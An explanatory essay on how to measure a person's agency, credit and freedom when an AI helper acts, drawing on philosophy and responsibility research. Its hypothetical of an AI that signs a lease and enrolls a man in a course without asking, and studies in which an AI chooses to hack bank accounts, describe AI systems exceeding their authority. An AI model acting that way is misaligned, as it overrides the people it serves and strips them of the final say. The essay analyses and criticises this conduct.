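Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a person can have high empowerment and still be unable to get anything they care about. In their example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. Under the first policy, the assistant blocks all four goals but lets the person flip one of seven switches, or none, at each step. This allows 512 possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. Under the second policy, the assistant freezes the switches and unblocks the goals. This allows only 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits, but the person can reach any of the four goals with certainty. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the first policy.

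A measure that includes the person's goals can fail in another way. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define "goal revelation" as the information an observer could gain about someone's goal by watching what happens. In their example, a person pursues one of two goals, and an interface delivers that goal 90% of the time. Someone then rewires the interface so that pursuing either goal delivers the other. The person now never gets what they pursue, but revelation stays at 0.9 bits because an observer can still work out the goal by reversing the result.

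Both examples are constructed, so the researchers also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, with no useless switches or crossed wires. In 57.8% of these environments, the state with the most empowerment was also the state with the most revelation. The two measures therefore often differ on which situation is best for the person, even in conditions that favour agreement.

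A third measure in the same paper comes from Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. For each possible goal, it gives the probability that a person would attain that goal if they pursued it. For a single goal, this is Barry's success with luck still included, so a guaranteed outcome scores 1. Comparing goals that exclude each other shows a difference between the two AIs. Under the flat-gift AI, the woman can finish with exactly $1,000,000 by idling or exactly $1,999,750 by working, so each goal has probability 1. Under the top-up AI, the first has probability 1 and the second 0.

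A helper that guarantees one of two incompatible results rules out the other. So if the probabilities of attaining each of several incompatible goals when the person pursues it add up to more than 1, the result must depend on which goal the person pursues. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this reasoning to prove a minimum for revelation from attainment alone. This method suits careers and marriages better than Barry's subtraction because it needs only a list of things the person might want, not a single target or a scale.

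### When causes interact

The credit for some results cannot be divided among the people who contributed. The biologist Richard Lewontin illustrated this in "The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" (1974) with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks. If one lays bricks and the other mixes the mortar, neither the number of bricks nor the volume of mortar gives their shares of the wall. Lewontin was criticising attempts to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to environment. The philosopher Elliott Sober addressed the general problem in "Apportioning Causal Responsibility" (1988).

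The effects of two causes add up if the result with both, minus what each would produce without the other, plus what would happen with neither, equals zero. For the flat gift, the sum is $1,999,750 − $999,750 − $1,000,000 + $0 = $0. The woman's work adds the same amount with or without the gift, so her share is what she earned, or 49.99% of the total. For the top-up AI, the sum is $1,000,000 − $999,750 − $1,000,000 + $0 = −$999,750. Her work adds $999,750 if the AI is absent and nothing if it is present, and no fact about the year determines which figure is her contribution.

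The contribution view gets its 99.975% from accounts of who paid what. Tracing payments establishes only where the dollars came from, so the method cannot be extended to a result like a recovery from illness, where an AI found the treatment, the patient kept to a hard regimen for a year, and neither would have achieved anything without the other. Assigning shares of such a result requires an additional rule.

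### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known rule in 1953. Participants join one at a time, and each is credited with the amount the result improves when they join, averaged over all possible orders. These averages always add up to the whole result, so they can be treated as shares of it. *Success versus decisiveness* notes that Shapley and Martin Shubik applied the rule to voting a year later and interpreted a voter's score as the chance of casting the deciding vote.

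Shapley did not discuss helpful machines, so the figures here come from applying his formula to the income example. With the top-up AI, if the woman comes first, she adds $999,750 and the AI adds $250. If the AI comes first, it adds $1,000,000 and she adds nothing. Her average over the two orders is $499,875, or 49.99% of the million. With the flat-gift AI, she adds $999,750 in either order, which is also 49.99% of the $1,999,750 total.

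So the Shapley value gives her the same share, to two decimal places, whether everything above the gift depends on her or nothing does. In the top-up case, her share is 99.975% if she is counted first, as on the contribution view, and zero if she is counted last, as on the dependence view. The Shapley value is the average of the two. Averaging may be a fair way to split a bill between two people with reasonable claims, but it doesn't settle which view is right.

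Her share also depends on what "the AI without her" means. It is 49.99% if the phrase means the AI with an idle recipient, whom the AI would pay a million. If it means the AI with no recipient, the AI alone adds nothing, and her share rises to 99.99%.

A person's share also depends on the units used to measure the result. The boy's bridge would have held six kilograms without his mother's repairs and ten with them. A bridge she built alone would also have held ten. Measured in kilograms, his Shapley share is 30%. But if the result is "a bridge that holds ten kilograms", his share is zero, even though he did nearly all the work, because he adds nothing whether he is counted before or after his mother.

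Splitting one participant into two has an odder effect. Suppose the top-up AI consists of a planner and a payment system, and both are needed to make a payment. The woman now adds her full earnings unless she comes last of the three, so her share rises from 49.99% to 66.65%, though nobody has behaved differently. The rule may still be useful for dividing a reward among parties who agree on who counts as a separate participant.

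### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern measure responsibility by how far an action was from being critical, meaning that the result depended on it. Unlike shares, these degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to one. If *N* is the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the result depend on the action, the degree of responsibility is 1/(*N* + 1). It is 0 if the action was not a cause.

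The main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any supporter could have reversed the result by switching, so *N* is 0 and each supporter has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters have to switch before one more switch would change the result, so *N* is 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. At 1001–0, each has responsibility 1/501. These degrees of responsibility are not shares of a single total, since those of the six supporters in the 6–5 election add up to 6.

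The definition was partly a response to cases with a backup. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have broken without her throw, which therefore made no difference by the plain test of dependence. Chockler and Halpern count her throw as a cause because whether the bottle broke would depend on it if Billy did not throw. Removing his throw takes one change, so Suzy's responsibility is 1/2.

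Suzy's responsibility is either 1/2 or 1, depending on which hypothetical situations are allowed. Suppose Suzy does not throw and Billy does, but his rock still fails to hit the bottle. His rock did not hit it in the actual case either, so holding that fact fixed requires no change to the actual situation, and her responsibility becomes 1. But this hypothetical contradicts the assumption that Billy never misses, and Chockler and Halpern suggest excluding such situations as unreasonable. A later restatement of the theory, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), makes Suzy's score depend on which situations the model permits.

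The top-up AI is in Billy's position, so the woman's responsibility for the result "at least $500,000" again depends on what we may suppose. If we may suppose that she idles and the AI still pays only $250, her work has responsibility 1. If the AI's policy rules that out, we have to switch the AI off first, and her responsibility is 1/2. Under the flat-gift AI it is also 1/2, because she would have had $500,000 without working unless somebody removed the gift. Her decisiveness for the target is 0 in all these versions. The degree of responsibility can therefore be positive for work that a backup made unnecessary, which seems right for the boy who spent two weeks on his bridge, but it is a bad guide to whether he could have ended up without one.

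Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is roughly the responsibility a person should expect to have, given what they know. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman holding it has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. For good results, the corresponding number would measure how much of the result a person had reason to think was up to them. A boy who doesn't know about his mother's plan would get a high score for a bridge that was never in doubt. Chockler and Halpern leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, and they say that judgements of moral responsibility need both.

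### A human's part in an automated system

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, rejected the 1/(*N* + 1) formula for people who work with machines. It applies to one known set of actions after the event, whereas a designer needs an average over events that have not yet happened. It also does badly when human and machine perform tasks that depend on each other. Their own measure takes the output *Z* of the combined system and everything *Y* that the machine has sensed, inferred and selected:

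responsibility = *H(Z | Y)* / *H(Z)*

*H* is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the output that remains once one knows everything about the machine. It is 0 if the machine's state fully determines the output, and 1 if the output is independent of the machine.

Douer and Meyer apply this to a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or "noise", while a human operator with separate information decides whether to fire. Although the operator always makes the final decision, they conclude that the human's share of responsibility is often low, because a rational operator with a good classifier will mostly follow its classifications. They infer that a promise to keep a human "in the loop" can mislead. Their calculations assume that operators know how reliable the machine is and that conditions stay stable, which they admit may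 not be true of real systems.

A drawback of the measure is that it counts anything the human does that can't be predicted from the machine's state as the human's contribution, including mistakes. Suppose targets and noise are equally common, and an operator copies an unbiased classifier but randomly reverses one in ten of its verdicts. The operator scores 0.47. An operator who ignores the classifier and tosses a coin scores 1. An expert who independently reaches the same correct verdicts as a perfect classifier scores 0, despite being ready to overrule it if it went wrong.

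The formula does even worse when the helper responds to the person. Suppose the woman is as likely to work as to idle, and let *Y* be the gift that the top-up AI makes based on its forecast of her choice. Her score is 0.67 if the AI forecasts by tossing a coin, 0.82 if its forecasts are 90% accurate, and 0.89 if they are 99% accurate. Over the same range, the money that depends on her falls from $999,750 to $19,995. With a perfect forecast, her total never varies, and the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

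The score moves the wrong way because conditioning on the gift holds the gift fixed, and with $250 already in her account, nearly everything depends on whether she works. Douer and Meyer's use of the measure avoids this problem because their classifier reacts to objects in the sky and not to the operator. The measure should not be applied without changes to a personal assistant, which does react to its user.

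*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) tested experimentally whether people's sense of responsibility follows such a score. It compared the responsibility predicted by the theory with the responsibility computed from participants' actions and the responsibility they reported. Higher predicted responsibility was associated with higher values of the other two. About half of the effect of predicted responsibility on reported responsibility came through participants' measured actions. When the analysis also included participants' opinions of their own and the system's abilities, the estimated indirect effect was 2.08 (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.66). People who use decision aids therefore have some sense of how much they contribute, but the experiments do not establish that they would notice help they could not see.

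### How people assign causation between a human and an AI

Everyday judgements of causation follow none of these formulas closely. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) gave participants in Britain and the United States short stories in which a user and an AI together cause losses by hacking bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how far each had caused the losses. They also rated how much each was to blame, how far each could have foreseen the losses, and how likely the losses would have been without each one's contribution.

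In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to make money and an AI that chooses hacking as the means. They rated the AI 80.4 for causation and the user 42.2. The second study, with 159 recruits, varied who chose the goal and the means. When the user chose both, participants rated the user higher, at 82 compared with 62.2 for the AI. When the AI chose only the means, they rated the AI 79.5 and the user 50.9. When the AI chose both, the ratings were 78.1 for the AI and 48 for the user. The group sizes in the paper add up to three more than the number recruited, but this error is too small to explain the differences in ratings.

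In the version where the user specified everything, participants thought the losses would have been about as unlikely without the user as without the AI, yet they rated the user as 20 points more causal than the AI. Their idea of causation evidently includes something besides counterfactual dependence. Carro and Lagnado suggest that it is autonomy, because people see an AI that follows detailed orders as someone else's tool.

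Participants also attributed more causation to a human than to an AI in the same role. A third study swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a person did the hacking. When the AI set only the goal, participants rated the person above 90 for causation and the AI below 30. A human who had set the same goal for an AI had received 50.9. Two further studies added other possible causes to the story. A developer who had neglected or ignored safety tests received high ratings, and the user's rating fell while the AI's stayed much the same. When the story described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the rating of a user who had set only the goal fell from 50.9 to 25.0.

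That last drop resembles one that occurs with the Shapley value, which depends on how one counts the parties. If a result needs both a user and an AI, each gets half the credit, but if the AI is counted as two components and the result needs both, the user gets a third. Neither drop reflects anything the user did. A person's sense of having achieved something with an AI's help might shrink in the same way if a company advertised its assistant as a team of specialists.

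These studies are about crimes, though, and people may not assign praise the way they assign blame. In the stories where the AI chose to hack, the AI was also the one that broke a rule, and other research has found that people give higher causation ratings to whoever breaks a rule. None of the stories included an AI that would have produced the same result whatever the user did, so how people would judge the top-up AI remains untested.

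### Matching the formula to the question

Someone who wants to know whether a person's choices can still change a result once a helper is involved needs a measure of dependence that includes the helper's policy. Assigning credit is also a legitimate purpose, for instance when a school awards a ribbon, and it calls for a measure of shares. The table applies the measures to the woman's income, with a perfect forecast in the top-up case. The Douer and Meyer score assumes that she is equally likely to work or idle.

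| Measure | Question it answers | No AI | Top-up AI | Flat-gift AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in total | How much money depends on whether she works? | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Decisiveness, "more than $1,500,000" | How much does trying raise her chance of this target? | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Decisiveness, "at least $1,000,000" | The same, for a lower target | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Empowerment over her balance | How many different balances can she bring about, in bits? | 1 | 0 | 1 |
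| Traced share | What fraction of the money did she earn? | 100% | 99.975% | 49.99% |
| Shapley share | What does she add, averaged over orders of joining? | 100% | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| Degree of responsibility, "at least $500,000" | How close was her work to being critical? | 1 | 1/2, or 1 if the $250 stays fixed | 1/2 |
| Douer and Meyer's score | How much of the variation in her total does the AI's conduct leave unexplained? | 1 | Undefined | 1 |

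## Receiving what you would have chosen

The measures of dependence so far mostly compare things a person might do, such as working and idling. They are of little use when a helper works out what a person wants and provides it before the person does anything. Suppose a man has a dull job, a lease about to expire and a damaged knee. An AI correctly predicts that, if he sat down to decide, he would train as a joiner, rent a small flat near his sister, and try physiotherapy before surgery. It can sign for him, and it does so without asking. On Monday he finds he has a place on a joinery course, a new lease and an appointment with a physiotherapist.

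He has exactly what he would have chosen, but he has chosen none of it. Philosophers disagree about whether he has lost any freedom.

### Effective power and direct control

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen argued that getting what one would choose is a kind of freedom, whoever brings it about. He developed the idea in "Liberty as Control" (1982), in the Dewey Lectures, published as *Well-being, Agency and Freedom* (1985), and in *Inequality Reexamined* (1992). A person has effective power over a result if it follows what they would choose, even when somebody else operates the controls. They have direct control if they bring the result about by choosing it themselves. Sen later added that the people at the controls must act as they do because the person would choose it.

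Sen's examples are ordinary. The police keep a street safe for someone who does not want to be mugged. Doctors withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because she would have refused it, although they think this lowers her chances of recovery. A public programme gets rid of malaria for people who would choose to live without it. He sees a gain in freedom in each case, though the person who gains does nothing. He also has a practical reason for valuing effective power: it is often very hard, and perhaps impossible, to give each person every lever of control over their own life (quoted in Begon, 2015, *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*).

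In *Freedom of Choice*, Sen (1987) argues that the extent of a person's freedom matters as well as what they receive, and that it can shrink even if they receive the same thing. Standard consumer theory judges a shopper's options by the best one, so by that standard a shopper who loses all the others is no worse off. Sen objects that this confuses the extent of someone's freedom with its effect on their interests. If the AI turned down every other flat in the city on the man's behalf, he would be no worse off under the standard theory, but on Sen's view he might be less free.

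Barry's decisiveness formula shows what the man's results depend on. If "trying" means applying for the joinery course, his decisiveness is 1 − 1 = 0, because the AI gets him a place whether or not he applies. But the formula also works with preferring in place of trying:

P(joinery place | he prefers joinery) − P(joinery place | he prefers something else) = 1 − 0 = 1

The result therefore depends entirely on the man's preference and not at all on a decision. If he had preferred a different career, he would have had a different career. With the top-up AI, by contrast, the woman's total would still have been a million dollars if she had had a lasting taste for idleness. If an outcome were up to a person whenever it depended on their settled dispositions, his AI would have left everything up to him.

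The answer is different in the malaria case. If one resident preferred a malarial marsh, the authorities would still drain it, so for any single resident the difference is 1 − 1 = 0. The outcome matches each resident's preference without depending on it. Perhaps it depends on what residents in general prefer, but that is a much weaker kind of power for any one resident.

### Cohen's objection

The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that Sen was stretching the word "freedom" to cover things that are good for another reason. In his simplest example, food nourishes a baby and keeps it healthy, which matters apart from any pleasure the baby takes in it. But the baby does not get these benefits by exercising an ability. Adults benefit in the same way from sunlight, a nutrient drip or surroundings free of malaria. Cohen concluded that being supplied with a good is different from exercising a freedom,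 even if the good is exactly what the person would have wanted.

Cohen was criticizing Sen's "capability approach", which holds that a society should be judged by what its members are able to do and be. Olsaretti (2005) describes Cohen's criticism as a dilemma. Either Sen's definition of freedom is too broad, because it includes benefits people receive passively, or his idea of a good life is too "athletic", because it implies that people benefit only from what they actively achieve. Cohen wanted Sen to admit that passive benefits count, and to stop calling them freedom.

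Cohen returned to the subject in *Amartya Sen's Unequal World* (1994), a review of *Inequality Reexamined*. By Begon's account, he distinguished two values in the successful exercise of freedom: the world conforming to a person's will, and the person making it conform. Cohen thought that doing it oneself sometimes has little value. On this view, the AI benefited the man on Monday morning without increasing his freedom, and whether he should mind is a further question.

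Begon accepts Cohen's claim that freedom requires control, but argues that this is a good reason for governments to promote control. A theory of what governments owe people need not list everything that is good for them. It can require control because otherwise officials would decide what people would want and deliver it. Awkwardly, this seems to imply that people should have control over whether there is malaria around them. Olsaretti thinks it would be implausible to insist on that, but Begon is willing to accept it.

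The malaria case is a poor guide to the joinery course, however. Residents share one marsh, so they cannot each decide whether it is drained, and hardly anyone would want to keep it. With careers, one person can become a joiner while a neighbour becomes a nurse, and people's preferences differ widely. Sen's practical reason for settling for effective power was that individuals cannot directly control everything that affects their lives. That reason has much less force here, because an AI that can find each person a career can also ask them which career they want.

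### Whatever he preferred, and whoever's favour he had

In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends Sen on this point. He agrees that freedom does not always require a person to make the choice, provided that their preference is "decisive". By a preference he means a disposition to choose, which a person can have without ever acting on it. The preference is decisive only if the person gets the result because they prefer it, so getting it regularly is not enough.

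Suppose the AI knows only that 80% of men with this man's background would choose joinery, so it enrols all of them. Most of them, including him, get what they would have chosen. But his own preference made no difference, since he would have been enrolled in joinery even if he had wanted to be a nurse. Pettit would say that this satisfies his preference but doesn't make him free.

One of Pettit's two tests is whether a person's preference would prevail whatever it was. The table compares two AIs that both forecast the man's preference correctly.

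| What he would choose | Responsive AI arranges | AI that favours joinery arranges |
|---|---|---|
| Joinery | Joinery | Joinery |
| Nursing | Nursing | Joinery |
| Keeping his present job | Nothing | Joinery |

He would in fact choose joinery, so he receives the same thing from both. Only the responsive AI passes Pettit's test. The reason for caring about the other rows is an argument that Pettit takes partly from Isaiah Berlin. If it were enough to get what one actually prefers, a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer prison. The man with the AI that favours joinery could likewise free himself by coming to like joinery, although nothing about his situation would have changed. (An AI that changed his tastes to match its plans would exploit the same gap, but it raises further questions about whether a preference is a person's own.)

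Pettit's other test is whether the preference would prevail without anyone's favour. He imagines a ruler with a huge oil income who decides, perhaps on a whim, to provide his poor subjects with plenty of food, excellent teachers from abroad, and flights to the best hospitals when they are seriously ill. The ruler may be happy for people to decline any of this, so their preferences prevail whatever they are, but only while he is in the mood. The argument about prison applies here too. A subject who has fallen out of favour could regain it by learning to flatter the ruler, and Pettit thinks it absurd that anyone could become free in this way.

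Sen did not fully accept this addition. According to Begon, he treats a disabled woman as equally able to leave her house whether volunteers always help her out of goodwill or servants have to obey her. Pettit's test distinguishes the two cases, and Begon agrees with him, because the volunteers may lose their goodwill and the woman may have to work to keep it. Pettit is worried about domination, which is subjection to a power that others could use at will. The man's AI resembles the volunteers unless something obliges it to serve him.

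Pettit considers the test of favour more important to his argument than the test of content. He expects the argument about content to have little effect on critics such as the philosopher Richard Arneson, who can reply that being fed and healthy is what matters, and that the ability to starve if one prefers is a luxury. Pettit adds that the two kinds of independence are hard to separate in practice, because an agency strong enough to stop people refusing a benefit could presumably also stop them getting it.

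These tests allow for quite passive forms of control. A helper may follow someone's earlier instructions or what they now say they want. A person may also leave an arrangement alone only because it gives them what they prefer, and be ready to change it if it stops doing so. Pettit calls this "virtual" control. He uses a similar idea to defend Sen's police example. The police respond to a preference that citizens share, and the citizens would force them to change if they ignored it. He admits that this gives people only a modest, collective form of freedom, which fits the malaria case's low score for any single resident.

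The arrangement the AI made on Monday without being asked does not clearly give the man even virtual control. He did not know about it, so he could not have left it running for a reason. The AI read his mind accurately and happened to act on what it read.

### Nozick's result machine

Robert Nozick, who also published Newcomb's problem, imagined a machine that raises the same issue in a purer form. He introduces it in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a few lines after his better-known experience machine. *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974) describes a tank in which a person floats with electrodes attached to the brain and seems to write a great novel or make a friend, believing it is all happening. Nozick expects most readers to refuse to plug in for life, and he infers that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside.

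He then imagines further machines, each designed to supply what the last one lacked. People want to be a certain sort of person, so a transformation machine makes them one. They may also want to make a difference to the world, so a result machine produces whatever result they would have produced. In joint activities, it adds exactly what they would have contributed.

Nozick's experience machine gives a person the feeling of having built a table when there is no table. His result machine produces the real table that the person would have built, flaws included, and other people can use it. So complaints about delusion or lost contact with the world do not obviously apply to the result machine. Nozick gives no detailed argument against it. He says only that the most disturbing thing about all these machines is "their living of our lives for us", and that perhaps people want to live their own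 lives, in contact with reality.

The result machine also differs from the AI in the man's case in that it produces what a person would have *produced*, whereas the AI arranges what he would have *chosen*. If the man would have chosen joinery but applied late and missed the course, the result machine would leave him without a place, and the AI would get him one. The result machine therefore gives its user no advantage. It reproduces the life he would have led and removes only his part in leading it. If someone still feels that this life is missing something, the reason can't be that the user gained an undeserved advantage or that the result ignores what he is like.

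The result machine is a good test of whether doing things matters apart from results, but the only evidence it provides is the reader's reaction. Someone who would happily let the machine fill in a tax return may refuse to let it raise a child. Some results also probably can't be separated from the activity. A machine can make a table for a man, but it can't make it true that he spent a winter learning to cut joints. Restating his views in 1989, Nozick wrote that people want their own free choosing, among other things, to be real. Like the experience machine, the result machine can't supply this, because it only needs to work out what the person would have chosen.

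### Consent he would have given

The AI might defend itself by pointing out that the man would have agreed. Doctors reason this way when they give an unconscious patient a blood transfusion. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) tries to explain why hypothetical consent sometimes matters, despite two strong reasons to think it never could.

The simpler reason is that consent a person would have given is not consent. Permission has force because somebody gives it. To Enoch, claiming that hypothetical consent is enough is like telling a thirsty person that there would have been water under other conditions.

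The other reason is that hypothetical consent seems redundant. Suppose doctors may treat the patient because she would have consented, and she would have consented because she wants to live. Then they may treat her because she wants to live, and her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. Enoch replies by comparing hypothetical consent to solubility. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If all that matters for some biological effect is that the substance dissolves, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented from fear of death, from duty to her family or from a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctors may treat her whichever reason she would have had, her hypothetical consent is a real part of the explanation of why they may. Enoch presents this as a way to resist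 the objection, not as proof that hypothetical consent matters.

To decide when it matters, he looks at why people want actual consent. Sometimes they want it for non-alienation (fit with their deep commitments) and sometimes for sovereignty (having the final say).

Enoch illustrates non-alienation with two patients who would both refuse a transfusion, a Christian Scientist on religious grounds and another patient because he is afraid of needles. If both arrive unconscious, Enoch thinks doctors may treat the anxious patient, but that treating the Christian Scientist is at least more troubling. A forecast of what the patients would say cannot explain the difference, because both would say no. Enoch's explanation is that the Christian Scientist's refusal is deeper. She wants to have her desire to refuse and wants to act on it, so overriding her refusal attacks something central to who she is.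 The anxious patient may see his fear as an obstacle and want to be rid of it.

This creates a difficulty for the man's AI even if its predictions are perfect. Suppose he would choose physiotherapy only because hospitals frighten him, and he sees this fear as keeping him from the active life he wants. If the AI arranges physiotherapy, it gives him what he would have chosen but acts against his deeper commitments. The AI would have to decide whether to serve the choice or the commitments.

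In the hardest version of this problem, Enoch imagines a sincere Christian Scientist who would give in to the wish to live and ask for the transfusion. If the patient is awake and asks, Enoch thinks it is clear that the doctors should give it. If the patient is unconscious but *would* have asked, Enoch is unsure. He suggests only that this case differs from both the case of a firmer believer and the case of a patient without that faith.

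Sovereignty is simpler, because hypothetical consent cannot replace actual consent even partly. Enoch's daughter, worried about his health, keeps the salt at her end of the dinner table. If he says that he understands the risk and still wants the salt, and she refuses to pass it, she violates his autonomy, even though none of his deep commitments involves salt. The decision was his to make, so what he would have decided in other conditions is irrelevant.

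The paper's closest example to the AI's conduct is in a footnote, which credits it to Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. Even if you predicted the "yes" perfectly, you could still wrong the colleague by relying on it. If the man is like this colleague, even Sen's effective power requires the AI to ask. He wants joinery and wants to have picked it himself, so the AI has satisfied only part of his preference.

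Enoch allows a little room for interpretation. Correcting an obvious slip in a composer's score may respect her sovereignty. But if she is in the room and insists that the note is right, changing it does not respect her final say. He thinks sovereignty is no longer relevant in the same way when patients are unconscious, which is why hypothetical consent can do so much to justify treating them. The man with the damaged knee was awake all weekend and could have answered the AI in a minute, so it does not have the excuse that doctors have when a patient cannot speak.

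How much having the final say matters depends on the decision. Enoch thinks that hypothetical consent could never make sex permissible, because having the final say matters tremendously there. He takes a similar view of politics, where a dictatorship whose policies fitted everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship. Monday's dinner is probably a minor decision for the man, unlike his career, home and treatment.

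### What would make the arrangement acceptable

These philosophers can all accept that the man is better off. Cohen insists that people can benefit from what they do not achieve, Pettit says that the oil ruler's subjects live much better than before, and Enoch grants that fit with deep commitments counts in favour of an arrangement. They also agree that the man's getting what he wants does not prove that he was in charge, but they differ over what is missing.

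On Sen's account, perhaps nothing is missing, as long as the AI arranged these things because the man would choose them and he did not want to choose them himself. Pettit would also require a guarantee that the AI would have followed his preferences had they been different, and that it could not withdraw its help at will. Cohen would count the arrangement as a benefit but would not call it freedom until the man had real control. These additions concern the AI's policy and the man's power over it, so they could all be in place before Monday without changing anything he finds when he wakes up.

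Nozick is concerned with what is left for the man to do, and this differs between the three arrangements. The AI has found him a place on a course, but he still has to learn joinery. Physiotherapy also consists largely of exercises he must do himself. The flat leaves him less to do, because most of the activity lay in looking at places and choosing one. Making one such arrangement doesn't amount to living his life for him. If the AI made every such choice for forty years, he would still work, exercise and visit his sister, but he would have given up deciding, which is part of living.

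Enoch's sovereignty requires the man to have a real say. The AI could give him one afterwards by letting him cancel, and whether he kept the joinery place would then depend on his decision again. For the course, this may be nearly as good as being asked, because he can leave in the first week and lose very little. A lease is harder to escape, and the other flat may be taken by then. If he would have chosen surgery and the AI had arranged for him to wake up with a repaired knee, the right to cancel would be useless. So the case for asking beforehand is strongest where an arrangement is hard to undo.

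An AI can easily ask the man about three large decisions, but being asked about everything would exhaust him, and Sen's remark about the levers of control applies again. A standing instruction would solve much of this problem. Pettit already counts a person's past instructions as one way their preference can stay in control, and an instruction, unlike a prediction, is the person's own decision. The man could tell the AI to book any medical appointment it thinks he would want, but to bring him every question about where he lives.

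## Relying on a provider that could stop or change its mind

A standing instruction about medical appointments would put the man with the joinery place in charge of them only as long as his AI kept obeying it. A helper that follows one policy now could later change it or stop helping altogether.

The girl whose father owns a workshop is in the same position, because her "yes, please" works only while he is willing.

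| | Her father is still willing | Her father has changed his mind |
|---|---|---|
| She says "yes, please" | Finished bridge | No bridge |
| She says nothing | No bridge | No bridge |

By Barry's formula, the girl's decisiveness is 1 while her father is willing and 0 once he changes his mind. If there is a 99% chance that he is willing, it is 0.99. Suppose that a boy who works alone ends up with a sound bridge 60% of the time if he tries and never if he doesn't. His decisiveness is 0.6, so by this formula the girl's bridge depends more on her than the boy's does on him. But the formula measures only the size of the risk, so it doesn't distinguish between the boy having no bridge because of bad glue and the girl having none because somebody has decided that she shouldn't.

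### Measuring self-sufficiency

Will Pearson's *Towards a measure of Autonomy and what it means for EA* (2017) proposes a measure of autonomy that takes other agents into account. He posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do as much good as they can. He defines autonomy as the ability to do a thing by yourself. This is quite different from self-government, since a hermit can be self-sufficient and still act on compulsions he hates.

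The measure starts with a single activity and its capability footprint, which is roughly the volume of physical space that the activity requires. The footprint of switching on a light includes the wiring, the grid, the power stations, the people who maintain them, and the miners who supply the fuel. Those people could stop work, so nobody on the grid switches on a light autonomously. An activity can still be autonomous if its footprint is large. A traveller with a map and compass relies on the Earth's molten iron core, which is enormous, but she navigates autonomously because no agent runs it. A traveller who uses GPS does not, because she relies on satellites that their owner could stop maintaining.

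Pearson accepts that, in principle, an activity could rely on others and still be autonomous. Breathing relies on a vast number of plants, but they won't all suddenly stop making oxygen, so a person can treat them as part of the environment. An ideal free market would be similar, because if one company stopped selling a product, another would sell it instead. But real markets have monopolies, regulations and patents, so Pearson assumes for his measure that an autonomous activity can't involve other humans.

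He then picks out a person's vital set, the activities that sustain her and give her life meaning. He takes the footprint of every activity in the set that she cannot do autonomously and forms their union, which counts shared space once. The smaller this combined footprint, the fewer agents can disrupt her life. But she could shrink it by going back to Stone Age tools, and then she could do very little. So Pearson divides one by the other:

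vital capability density = number of activities in the vital set ÷ volume of the combined footprint

He thinks density has probably risen through history because both numbers have grown, but a ratio can fall even when both its parts grow. The formula also fails for someone wholly self-sufficient, whose combined footprint is zero.

A superintelligent helper causes a more serious problem. Suppose a woman's 100 vital activities rely on farms, hospitals and power stations that fill 10 million cubic metres. One AI then takes over all this work in a self-powered building of 100,000 cubic metres. Her density under Pearson's formula rises a hundredfold, yet the AI alone can now stop all 100 activities. Pearson would not welcome this, since he opposes a single AI that looks after everyone unless it is the only way to prevent something worse. He would rather increase people's own intelligence and shrink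 factories until people can make what they need. But his formula measures space, so it doesn't capture the woman's exposure, which depends on who can stop which activities.

The comments on the post mostly concern the reasons for wanting a small footprint. Pearson's were that the larger system might be fragile, have no use for you, act immorally or be hostile to you. One commenter pointed out that these reasons all treat self-sufficiency as a means to something else, such as safety or fair treatment. A good and very intelligent AI with no rivals would probably survive catastrophes, would treat people as they deserve whether or not it needed their work, and would not oppress them. Its designers could also build in a right to leave. Pearson's reasons would then no longer apply. The commenter added that the larger system might be in the right, for instance if it stopped a minority from keeping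 slaves.

Pearson replied that an AI that isn't omniscient can't foresee every threat to itself. It might rewrite itself on a mistaken premise, or parts of it might degrade into something like a cancer. The commenter answered that practically every moral view would treat the collapse of such an AI as a disaster, so the danger doesn't support autonomy in particular, which seems right. Pearson also suggested using self-sufficiency to break ties between equally happy futures, or as a stand-in for goods that are harder to calculate, but a stand-in is valuable only as a means to those goods. His case for a small footprint therefore depends entirely on how likely the provider is to fail or behave badly. Anyone who thinks that people lose something by relying on a perfectly dependable provider needs another argument.

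### The kind master

In Pettit's republican theory of freedom (unrelated to the American party), one agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when it is up to the interferer alone and nothing forces the interferer to track the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. An agent can dominate without ever interfering. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still dominated, because the slave can act freely only while the master allows it.

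Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies this to a benevolent superintelligence. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if we were lucky, computers might decide to keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that we would still be pets, even if our owners were kind. He expects people in this position to pander to the AI, as cats and dogs do to whoever feeds them, and to struggle to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

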